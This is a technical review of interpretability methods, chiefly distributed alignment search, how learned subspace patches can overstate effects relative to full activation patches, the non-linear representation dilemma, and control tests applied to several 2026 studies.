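A search like DAS has to find one direction that works for many pairs of inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz combine the pairs in a matrix M, the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). The mean effect of patching along d is then dᵀMd. Its largest possible value is M's largest eigenvalue, and the mean effect of the full patch is the sum of all of M's eigenvalues.

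With many pairs, the best single direction doesn't always exceed the full patch. Suppose that w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. The full patch has an effect of 1 on each pair, but no single direction has a mean effect above ½. Similarly, when Tanyel and Ayvaz used twenty different names in the indirect-object task, no single direction they found exceeded the full patch in any model, but DAS did once they allowed 16-dimensional subspaces.

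### Changing only the objective

The geometry sets the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a search ends up. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable and reaches zero only when its probability is 1. The model is rarely that certain, so the search can lower its loss by making the answer more probable than the model normally would. The sentiment direction was trained on the average logit difference after the patch, which has no limit.

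Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last state before the output, which is the residual stream at the last token after the final layer. Everything the model predicts next depends on this one activation, so a full patch there has exactly the total effect, the change in log odds from switching the whole input. They used 90 tasks and fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives:

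- *Cross-entropy* exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of task and model where they had found that some direction could. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect.
- *Squared error*, which penalised any difference between a patch's effect and the total effect for that pair, ended a median of 3.0% away from the total effect.
- *A divergence between next-token distributions*, which compares the patched model's predictions with those of the source run, gave medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect.

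Only the objective differed, so the result is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess. But this doesn't show that squared error finds the right direction. In the three-unit network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 matches the total effect on every pair, so its squared error is zero even though it is the original artefact.

The geometry also predicted how large the excess could be. In tasks with the same two answers throughout, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation was 79.7 degrees. This angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect with a median error that ranged from 2.1% to 5.6% across the models other than Gemma-2.

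Most of the exceptions to the cross-entropy result fit the theory too. In 27 of the 28, the base's answer was "ever", to which the models already gave a very low probability. Making "ever" even less likely would raise the log odds but barely change cross-entropy, so the search would barely favor it.

DAS's advantage over the full patch does not seem to arise because the full patch also transfers a second, opposing feature. In CausalGym's verb agreement tasks, for example, the two sentences can differ in noun as well as number, such as "senators" and "minister". When Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number, such as "senators" and "senator", DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of task and model, by about as much as before.

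The excess also remained in most tests on new names and wordings, which makes sense because a push that works equally well on every input also works on new ones. It often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction, but mainly in cases where no direction could exceed the total effect any more.

### Sites where the full patch does almost nothing

Earlier in the network, a full patch at one site usually produces only part of the total effect, and how much has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in six small models, for every region of the sentence at every second layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the full patch at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in input could reach.

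In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86%.

A full patch can understate a site's importance if the model needs information from two places at once. So Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each site together with one other region in the same layer and measured how much the site added. They used the larger of the two results as the site's effect in its *best context*. DAS still exceeded this at 15,998 sites.

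At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but the full patch did not, even in its best context. The median DAS effect at these sites was 4% of the total effect, but one in ten was above 43%. A researcher who mapped the network with DAS alone could conclude that the model uses all of these sites.

Much of the extra effect comes through attention. The activation at a token affects how much later tokens attend to it, and this relationship is far from linear. If the last token gives an earlier token 1% of its attention, the earlier token's attention score has to rise by about 4.6 for that share to reach one half. A full patch may leave the score almost unchanged, while a learned direction can raise it by combining a component that differs between the inputs with one that the attention head reads. The last token then receives information that the model would normally not use.

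To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched base run. This removed 58% of DAS's total excess over the full patch, but only 10% of the full patch's own effect. At the 4,300 sites, it removed 75% of DAS's effect. The share was much lower for verb agreement than for words like "any" that depend on an earlier negation. Freezing attention removed almost all of the excess at "cherished" but none at the last token, because the patch there acts directly on the activation that produces the answer.

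Changing the objective also changed the results at these sites. Patches trained with squared error to match the total effect still had a larger effect than the full patch, since most sites carry only part of the total. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the full patch's effect at the same site as the target, the learned patch's effect ended close to it. We would expect roughly this from any search that works, but it shows that the size of a learned effect can't measure a site's importance, because the experimenter largely chooses that size in advance by setting the target.

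This is clearer with two directions that need no such training: the average difference between the two groups of activations, and the average gradient. Summed over all sites outside the indirect-object tasks, patching along the first had 0.88 times the effect of the full patch, and patching along the second had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect of the full patch.

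### What the CausalGym ranking measures

After Arora and colleagues corrected for meaningless answers, DAS no longer beat the full patch in Pythia-1B, averaging 3.34 against the full patch's 4.29. By this corrected score, DAS beat the full patch on the median task only in the two smallest models. This contrasts with their claim that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features".

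In six models where Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps, nearly all of DAS's lead over the full patch in uncorrected scores came from scoring higher at the same place. DAS could also have led by finding better places to intervene, since the benchmark uses each method's best region in every layer. But at the regions where DAS did best, the full patch in its best context did about as well as at its own best regions.

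They also found that the released code passed the token positions of the base and source in the wrong order, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. In the five model sizes they re-ran, correcting this mistake raised the difference-of-means score on those tasks from 58–78% of the full patch's score to 96–98%, and linear probes reached about the same level. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as the full patch. The mistake therefore accounts for some of DAS's published lead over simpler methods, but not for its lead over the full patch.

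The maps are still useful for tracing where information goes. In sentences beginning with "No" or "The", Arora and colleagues had inferred that Pythia-1B moves the negation from the first word to "that", then to an auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Patching the full state shows the same path. But the DAS patch also has a strong effect at the first word in later layers. From layer 6 to layer 8, its effect there is 1.1–1.4 times the total effect, while that of the full patch is at most 6%. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect.

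The evidence for the sentiment result is much weaker. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the original code on the same model, Pythia-1.4B, and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range from 85.0% to 137.4%. The published 109.8% could therefore exceed 100% by chance. Across seven models, the range included 100% in six and was below it in the seventh. One of the six scored 198.8%, and its range included 100% only after an adjustment for the small number of test prompts. The code also trained the direction at a single adjective but then patched it at every token, so training never optimized the patch that produced the score.

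Benchmarks that report accuracy can hide the fact that a learned patch changes the output more than the full patch does. If the full patch already produces the source's answer on every pair, a stronger patch can't score higher. But where the full patch fails on some pairs, a stronger patch can succeed on them. This happened at 8,800 of the sites inside the network, where DAS was significantly more accurate than the full patch.

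### A three-step check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with the full patch at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of the full patch in its best context, with an uncertainty range. At the last state before the output, this is simply the total effect.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the full patch's effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
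3. If the full patch has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the model uses the site.

They also recommend freezing attention in every case, to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. The whole check needs at most five patched runs per test pair at each site. These are their results for the movie review, with effects as multiples of the total effect:

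| Site | DAS | Full patch, best context | Ratio | Share of DAS effect removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 88% |

The first two rows show no sign of inflation. The ratio of 0.62 isn't evidence against DAS either, because patching a direction alone can have a smaller effect than the site adds when it is patched together with another region. A high ratio doesn't mean that a site is unimportant. The model's answer has to pass through the last state before the output, yet the learned effect there is three times too large.

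### A faithful direction with an inflated effect

Makelov and colleagues found an MLP direction in GPT-2 Small, but patching the whole layer had no positive effect. The third step of the check would therefore have given a clear reason not to conclude that the layer carries name position.

They describe the direction they found in the residual stream as faithful to the model's computation "to a high degree", but patching it scored 140.7%, while patching the full activation scored 123.6%. To first order, the rest of the activation must therefore contribute about −17 percentage points.

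The right comparison here is the full patch at that site, not the total effect of switching the whole input. The total effect should be very small in log odds because the two test sentences differ only in the order of the names, so they have the same correct answer. The full patch has a large effect because it combines the position signal from one sentence with the names from the other.

The DAS objective rewarded shifting the logits as far as possible, with no target at which to stop, so we would expect an excess of this kind. The objective could also explain why the learned direction outperformed the gradient direction. Makelov and colleagues attribute that result to backup heads, but the patching scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

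The evidence that the S-inhibition heads write along this direction and the name movers read it still holds, but 140.7% is a poor estimate of how strongly the model uses it. The check measures the size of an effect, and patching a direction can exaggerate a concept's influence even when the direction carries the right concept.

### When the full patch is a poor reference

The formulas assume that the output responds almost linearly to changes in the activation. This assumption works well at the last state before the output, where the predicted and measured effects of the full patch differed by a median of 4% or less in all but one model. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its final logits. Its largest effects exceeded the prediction in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit.

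Inside the network, the approximation is much less reliable. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, which can change abruptly. The predicted and measured rankings of sites by excess also agreed only moderately, with a mean rank correlation of 0.62. The three-step check doesn't depend on the approximation, because it compares two measured effects.

Signals that cancel are a more serious problem. Suppose an activation has two units, a and b, the output is 3a − 2b, and both units rise from 0 to 1 when the input changes. The full patch changes the output by 1, and patching a alone changes it by 3. The formula gives a maximum change of about 3.05, along a direction that is almost exactly a. A search for the largest effect would therefore find a real signal, but the check would count two thirds of its effect as excess.

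Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect, which is what the full patch measures. That is a good reason not to credit the site with a net effect of 3, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the first unit. Researchers can test this with inputs that change one unit without the other, as in the pairs where only the noun's number changed. To find such inputs, they need to know what the opposing signal represents, and the test can't separate two signals that always change together.

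A full patch can also exceed the total effect, because it mixes states from two runs. In Pythia-410M, patching the adjective and verb of a movie review together had about 120% of the total effect in two layers, without any learned direction. A full patch can miss a site that matters only in combination with several others. The best-context version adds only one other region, so it would miss information that the model spreads across three.

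## Does a more flexible search find the truth or fit anything?

A more flexible search can find the truth or fit anything, and intervention accuracy alone doesn't show which it has done. Some networks store information in a form that no subspace patch can isolate, so a search limited to rotations will miss it. But Sutter and colleagues proved in July 2025 that a search allowed to use any transformation can match a network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. They also found that flexible maps can reach perfect accuracy on language models with random weights.

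### Sequences stored by scale

The case for non-linear maps is clearest in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. They used a version of DAS to look for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. Patching the subspace for position 3 should change only the third symbol the network repeats.

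| Hidden units | Sequences repeated correctly | Accuracy with a subspace for each position | Accuracy with a subspace for each pair of neighbors | Accuracy when patching by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

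The smallest networks repeat almost every sequence, but linear patches almost never work on them. These networks store each symbol at a different scale. As an analogy, suppose a single number stores two digits, the first at full size and the second at a tenth, so that 3 followed by 7 becomes 3.7. There is only one direction to patch along, so a patch replaces both digits. To change only the 7 to a 2, we have to subtract 0.7 and add 0.2. The patch in the last column does the same with vectors. It multiplies the learned vectors for the old and new symbols by a factor that depends on the position, then subtracts the old one and adds the new one.

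Patching by scale also scored 0.94 in the largest networks, where a subspace for each position works perfectly, so its success doesn't prove that a network stores symbols by scale. The evidence is better for the small networks. Linear patches failed in them, although DAS succeeded on a control network of similar size. The gates that control how much of each new symbol enters the state also closed gradually over the sequence, which would put the symbols at different scales.

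It is less clear that language models do anything similar. Geiger and colleagues wrote in their essay on computational explanation that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as non-linear, but a circle lies in a plane, and patching the whole plane would still transfer the day.

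### Any network, any algorithm

The theorem places no limit on the alignment map except that it must be reversible. It states that for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, there are alignment maps under which every interchange intervention produces the output the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are *countable*, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
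2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the network produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
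5. The network already gives the same output as the algorithm on every ordinary input.

Under the fifth assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that solves the same task as the network. These algorithms can still differ completely in their intermediate steps, which the patches are supposed to identify.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. At each layer:

1. Give every natural activation new coordinates, each of which identifies the entire input by itself. There are enough real numbers to do this because the inputs are countable.
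2. Assign one coordinate to each variable. Since the coordinate identifies the input, we can work out the variable's value by running the algorithm on that input.
3. Consider the combinations of coordinates that arise only when a patch mixes inputs. The network never produces them by itself, so we can choose which activation each one stands for.
4. For each of these combinations, work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap, and choose an unused activation that makes the network give that output. There are always enough, because a tiny change to a suitable activation doesn't change the output.

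In the pairs task from the first section, suppose the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, E, F, F). The network outputs "false" for both, but replacing the base's value of "left pair matches" with the source's should give "true". Suppose also that the map gives the base the coordinates (1, 1) and the source (2, 2). Swapping the first coordinate turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), which belongs to no input. The map can therefore send (2, 1) to any activation for which the network outputs "true". The patch would then succeed even if the network had never compared the left pair, because the map does the comparison and the rest of the network only has to be able to output "true".

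This is an extreme version of the original artefact. A patch along a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction moves every activation along that same direction, whereas this map sends each patched activation to its own destination. Building the map requires complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from examples, so they tested that separately.

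### Perfect scores on random weights

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The *identity map* only allows swapping groups of neurons. The *linear map*, which DAS normally uses, is a rotation or reflection of the activation space. The *non-linear map* is a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

They first repeated the pairs task, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved it almost perfectly. With linear maps, accuracy for the equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, as the paper that introduced DAS had also found, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. The variables therefore seem easier to find early in the network with linear maps, but not with more powerful ones. The most powerful maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which can't do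 the task.

Even the non-linear maps reached only about 50% accuracy for one algorithm, whose only variable was the identity of the first object. Training accuracy was at most 55% with 1.28 million examples, but over 99% with only 1,000. The activations still contained the first object's identity, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs checked had the same activation. But inputs with the same equality values had very similar activations. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the activations of such inputs was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose equality values differed. The map was probably not powerful enough to separate them.

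The second set of experiments used the name-identification task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps in the middle layer reached perfect accuracy on random weights at every model size. They also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than before training.

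The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the first step. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

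A random network still passes on information about the sentence, as the random MLP layer did in the GPT-2 Small control. A powerful map can turn that information into an activation that makes the later layers favor the right name.

### A test where the right answer is known

In a trained language model, nobody can be sure which algorithm is the right one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small networks to use a particular algorithm. The input contains three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two algorithms give this answer:

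- *And-Or-And* checks whether the left and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and right pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds.
- *And-Or* checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether the left or right pair does, and answers "true" if both checks succeed.

During training, they swapped the values of chosen neurons between inputs and rewarded the network for giving the output that one of these algorithms predicts. They then froze the network and searched for both algorithms. In the second layer of the networks trained on And-Or-And, linear maps scored about 100% for that algorithm and 75% for And-Or. In the networks trained on And-Or, they scored about 100% for And-Or and 65% for And-Or-And. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in both kinds of network, so their scores didn't show which one the network had learned.

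This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the random networks are, because these networks solve the task and run a known algorithm. But the comparison favors linear maps, since training placed each variable in a fixed group of neurons. A network trained to store its variables at different scales could have produced the opposite result, with the linear map missing the right algorithm.

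### What the limit on the map assumes

An interchange intervention accuracy of 95% therefore means little unless we know which maps the search could use. Allowing only rotations assumes that the model stores its variables in flat, perpendicular subspaces. If that is wrong, the search can miss a real variable, as it did in the small recurrent networks. If we drop the assumption, a good score is only weak evidence that the model uses the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem, because they can still find parasite features.

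A non-linear map can be restricted, though. The patch that Csordás and colleagues used can only rescale and exchange vectors according to a simple rule about position. It tests a specific hypothesis about how the network stores symbols, so it is much less able than a general-purpose neural network to produce the answer itself. But someone has to think of the hypothesis first, and here it came from looking at the network's gates.

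Researchers had a similar argument about probes. A simple probe may fail to predict a concept from a model's activations even though the concept is there in a more complicated form, while a powerful probe may succeed only because it has learned to compute the concept itself. They proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, reporting a probe's accuracy alongside its complexity, and preferring probes with a short description. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the argument.

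The theorem shows that interventions also have this problem once the alignment map is powerful enough, even though they were supposed to avoid it. In one way the problem is worse than with probes, which only read an activation, because an alignment map also determines which activation the rest of the network receives.

### Is generalisation the answer?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping between physical and computational states, almost anything implements almost any computation. A common reply was that the mapping must also preserve cause-and-effect relationships. The theorem is a stronger version of the argument because its mappings meet that requirement, at least for the interventions it covers.

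They respond by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem matches to it, because the map does let us control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they consider the algorithm a good explanation only if it also generalizes to new inputs. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find causal variables and showed that these help predict a model's behavior on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field on more general grounds and calls for deeper theoretical work, but doesn't discuss the theorem.

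Geiger and colleagues also emphasise that the maps were hard to find, and say even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but such networks learned nearly perfect maps for the equality variables and the name-order variable.

The best evidence for generalisation as a criterion comes from the name task. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, and the non-linear map found a false match in the random 410-million-parameter model. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the non-linear map failed on that model. On the trained model it still scored perfectly, and the linear map scored reasonably well.

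However, generalisation doesn't refute the theorem, because the map in the proof covers every possible input and would pass any test on new data. The criterion has to apply to how a researcher found the map. A search that sees only some inputs should produce a map that works on others. That is a reasonable requirement, and the lookup table fails it because its entries for some inputs can't be used to predict its entries for others.

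A learned map can pass a test on new inputs without describing the network. In the pairs task, the objects were random vectors, so the test inputs were almost certainly new, yet the maps still scored over 80% on random networks. With And-Or-And and And-Or, maps for the wrong algorithm also scored almost perfectly on newly generated examples. Predicting the network's ordinary answers wouldn't separate these two algorithms either, because they give the same answer to every input, unless the network made mistakes that one algorithm explained better or the task changed.

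A neural network used as an alignment map can learn the algorithm itself, and a map that does so will generalise. Harder tests, such as new names, make this less likely, but how much less depends on what the map can learn. Testing generalisation is therefore a useful check on a map whose flexibility is already limited, but it can't replace that limit.

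## Which tests separate a subspace the model uses from an artefact, and do recent studies run them?

Several tests together can make an artefact unlikely, but no single test separates a subspace the model uses from an artefact, because every artefact described so far passes at least one test. Four studies from 2026 that infer a representation from a learned subspace all include useful controls. Most of the controls show that the subspace outperforms random ones or works on new sentences. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the subspace when it runs unpatched.

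### Seven tests compared

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | When it cannot be applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing with a full patch | Effects at sites that normally pass nothing on, and inflated effects | Artefacts no stronger than the full patch (it also counts against real signals that cancel) | When the patch should produce an answer that neither input gives |
| Removing the null-space part | Directions that take their variation from dimensions the next layer ignores | Mixtures of two directions that later layers both read | When later components read every dimension |
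| Comparing with random subspaces | Changes that almost any intervention at the site would cause | Artefacts that a search finds by optimising | No restriction |
| Repeating the search on a random component, or with meaningless answers | Searches that succeed whatever the model has learned | Artefacts that depend on what the component learned | When a random component would leave the search no route to the output |
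| Testing on new wordings and tasks | Overfitting to the training sentences | Artefacts that work on every input | When the task has few possible inputs |
| Tracing which components write to and read from the direction | Directions along which no component normally writes the concept | Mixtures in which components write one part and read the other | When nobody knows the circuit |
| Measuring divergence | Activations, or later neurons, outside their natural range | Patches that produce an activation the model would produce for another input | When there are too few natural examples to define the range |

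The known artefacts fail different tests. The layer-8 direction in GPT-2 Small works on new names and wordings, but its effect far exceeds that of the full patch. In the three-unit network, patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 matches the full patch on every input but creates activations the network never produces. The patch that made gender control the verb can produce an activation that is ordinary for a plural subject, so a divergence check could miss it. Repeating the search with a different made-up rule would be more likely to raise suspicion.

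The full patch is the simplest comparison because it requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for two inputs of the same length, a full patch of every token in one layer has the same effect as switching the whole input. Most published experiments patch a single token, so a full patch in those experiments measures only what passes through that token.

A full patch is a fair reference only if the learned patch should produce the source's answer. For example, patching only the carry from 18 + 11 = 29 into 27 + 64 = 91 should give 81, but a full patch should give 29. The carry patch would therefore fail by this measure even if the model used a carry. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing pairs that differ only in the variable they are studying.

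Measures of divergence have the opposite weakness, because they also flag harmless patches. Liu and Chen tested several in a small synthetic network. They set each measure's threshold to catch 90% of the patches that relied on a hidden pathway, then applied it to patches that moved activations only within the null space. Three measures of distance from natural activations wrongly flagged 93–100% of these. Grant and colleagues' procedure flagged 4%, and Liu and Chen's own method, which is based on later neurons, flagged none.

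### Why is beating a random direction weak evidence?

A search picks the best of all possible directions, so its result should beat a random direction even at a site the model doesn't use. We can estimate by how much using Tanyel and Ayvaz's linear approximation, in which patching along a direction d has an effect of (d·Δ)(w·d). In n dimensions, the average effect over all random directions is (w·Δ)/n, which is the effect of the full patch divided by n.

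If the full patch has no effect, so that w·Δ = 0, random directions have an average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of about |w||Δ|/n. The best direction has an effect of ½|w||Δ|, which is n/2 standard deviations above the average. In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, where n is 768, that is 384 standard deviations. A learned direction could therefore beat every random direction a researcher tries, even though patching the whole site has no effect. This calculation is for one pair of inputs. A direction that has to work for many pairs usually gains less, but the test still compares a direction chosen for its effect with directions chosen at random.

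Random directions are a better control when the researcher chose the subspace without looking at its effect on the output. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) represents types of refusal as two-dimensional subspaces, found with principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation. These subspaces weren't optimised to change the output, so an effect larger than a random subspace's would be informative. A large effect still doesn't show that the subspace is specific to one behaviour. When Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace for one type of refusal, other types often changed about as much.

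A random subspace of the same size may be a poor control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes a subspace from a model's activations during fine-tuning and compares the result with removing a random one. A random subspace with k of d dimensions contains on average k/d of an activation's squared length. For eight dimensions out of 5,120, that is about 0.16%, while the subspace under study contains a much larger share. The comparison therefore can't show whether a difference in results comes from the particular subspace or from removing more of the activation, a limitation noted in the paper. The control also uses only one random subspace, so it can't show how much the result varies between random subspaces.

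The effects of random directions can vary widely. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) steered a Qwen model along random directions and found that three draws at the same layer switched between 2% and 57% of its answers. They therefore used 20 draws, which switched between 16% and 58%. Their own steering direction, the average difference between two groups of activations, switched 48%. It would have looked effective compared with the 2% draw alone, but it fell within the range of the 20 draws, so they concluded that it did no better than chance.

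A stronger control is to run the search where there is nothing to find. Makelov and colleagues did this with a random MLP layer, and Arora and colleagues did it with meaningless answers. In a discussion of an essay by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, a commenter recommends randomising the labels or reinitialising the model's weights as similar controls for probes and sparse autoencoders. They add that random weights are a weak control if they change the scale of the activations, and suggest giving each random matrix the same eigenvalues as the trained one. This advice applies to DAS too, because if the search fails on a random layer only because that layer's output is too small to matter, the failure isn't evidence that the trained layer represents the concept.

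### Why is null-space removal hard in the residual stream?

Removing the null-space part of a direction works well for the neurons of an MLP layer because only one matrix reads them. But many components read the residual stream, and usually no direction is exactly disconnected from all of them, so there is no null-space part to remove.

Makelov and colleagues could treat three name mover heads as the only readers because earlier work had traced the circuit. Someone studying metaphor has no comparable list of heads. If their list leaves out important readers, removing the supposed null space also removes signals the model uses, and a real representation can look like an artefact. If the list includes too many heads, their combined row space fills the whole residual stream and every direction passes the test.

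Every direction also passes the test in the last state before the output, but for a different reason. There, the log odds between two fixed answers depend almost entirely on one direction, so the row space has a single dimension and the test can't distinguish between directions, as in the three-unit network.

Grant and colleagues conclude that any divergence outside the null space of a network's layers could be harmful. Almost any divergence in the residual stream falls outside it, so the other tests are especially important there. All four of the 2026 studies patch the residual stream.

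### Four learned subspaces from 2026

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied whether a model represents that an answer is wrong, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked for a representation of whether a phrase is metaphorical, like "warm welcome", or literal, like "warm coffee".

Steele and colleagues studied how models keep different contexts apart, such as when a text says that a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. They claim that one subspace selects which context the model reads a value from, and that the same subspace does this for paintings, beliefs, memories and hypothetical situations.

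Trinley and colleagues tested three rules for choosing a person's pronoun. *Group binding* reuses the pronoun the text has already used for that person, *recency* repeats the most recent pronoun in the text, and *stereotype* picks the pronoun stereotypically associated with the person's occupation.

| Study | Site in the residual stream | Dimensions | Score | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
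| Cho and colleagues: correctness | Last token of the answer | Best results with 1–5 | AUC of 0.76–0.94 | Steering along random directions, removing the direction, rewording answers |
| Steele and colleagues: contexts | Token naming the object; layer 34 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B | 1–16 | 0.88–1.00 of answers switched in Qwen | Random subspaces, average difference, transfer to other contexts |
| Li and colleagues: metaphor | Full stop after the phrase | 16 or 32 | Accuracy of 0.64–0.84 | Average difference, transfer between topics, equal amounts of training data |
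| Trinley and colleagues: pronouns | A layer chosen for each rule | Learned by the search | Accuracy of 0.25–1.00 | Testing each subspace on the other rules, removing random attention heads |

The scores aren't comparable across studies. AUC, also called AUROC, here measures how well correct answers are ranked above incorrect ones, so 0.5 is chance.

### Does the patched site carry the information?

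The best evidence on this question is for metaphor, and it comes from a comparison that doesn't use the learned subspace. Li and colleagues chose where to intervene by patching whole activations, and found that the activation at the full stop strongly affects whether the model answers "literal" or "metaphoric". They then added the average difference between the activations for metaphorical and literal sentences. This intervention involves no training on the output, and it moves the activation only as far as the two groups differ on average.

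On sentences that the models had mislabelled, the average difference corrected 54–88% of the labels, depending on the model. The DAS subspace corrected 45–91%, and did better in four of the seven models. Ordinary differences between activations at the full stop are therefore enough to change the label, so we don't need a dormant pathway to explain why patching there works. But the DAS loss kept falling as the difference between the two answers' logits grew, so some of the 16 or 32 learned dimensions may only amplify the effect.

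Li and colleagues can't be sure that the subspace represents metaphor rather than something that accompanies it. For example, a welcome is more abstract than coffee, and the model could be using abstractness to choose the label. That would be a different problem from an artefact, because the model would still be using the subspace.

Most of the controls in the correctness study concern a different direction. Cho and colleagues trained a probe to recognise correct answers, then steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction. As they varied the steering strength, the model's error rate ranged from 61% to 52%, compared with 56% without steering. Random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The probe's training didn't use the steering effect, so the comparison with random directions is more informative than it would be for DAS. It shows that the probe's direction can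 influence the answers, but it doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses.

Cho and colleagues say that only DAS supports their claim that correctness has at most five causal dimensions. They define the DAS subspace as the dimensions where a patch flips "predicted correctness", which elsewhere in the paper means a prediction from the model's hidden state. If a classifier makes that prediction, the patch shows what the classifier responds to, and the model's later layers may respond to something else. Their test of removing the correctness direction has a similar limitation. Detection falls to chance, with an AUC of 0.48–0.51, but this measures what a classifier can recognise, not whether the model's own answers get worse.

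The limit of five dimensions is also uncertain. In Qwen2-7B, the AUC was 0.916 with three dimensions and 0.894 with 32. A 32-dimensional subspace can contain the three-dimensional one, so the decline may reflect how well the search works with more dimensions rather than how many dimensions the model uses.

In the mental-spaces study, the patched site clearly affects the answer, but it may come too late in the network. Steele and colleagues describe the patched layer as at or before the place where attention heads write the answer. But in Qwen2.5-3B, they find those heads in layers 31–33 and patch layer 34. The model may already have selected a colour by then, so the patch could replace the colour itself instead of the tag that determines which colour to read.

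This reading would fit the number of dimensions. The experiment uses four colours, and the differences between their scores need only three dimensions. DAS switched 88% of answers with one dimension, 97% with two and 100% with four. Another model, Falcon3-3B, provides better evidence for a tag. Patching one dimension in layer 13 was enough to switch every answer, and that layer is well before the heads that write the answer in layers 19–21.

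Steele and colleagues ruled out the possibility that one of their probes had just found a direction for colour. In texts without colours, a direction that separated "in reality" from "in the movie" for some properties, such as height or wealth, also separated them for other properties, with 83% accuracy in Qwen. A similar test of the learned subspace would train it on colours and then use it to switch between two heights.

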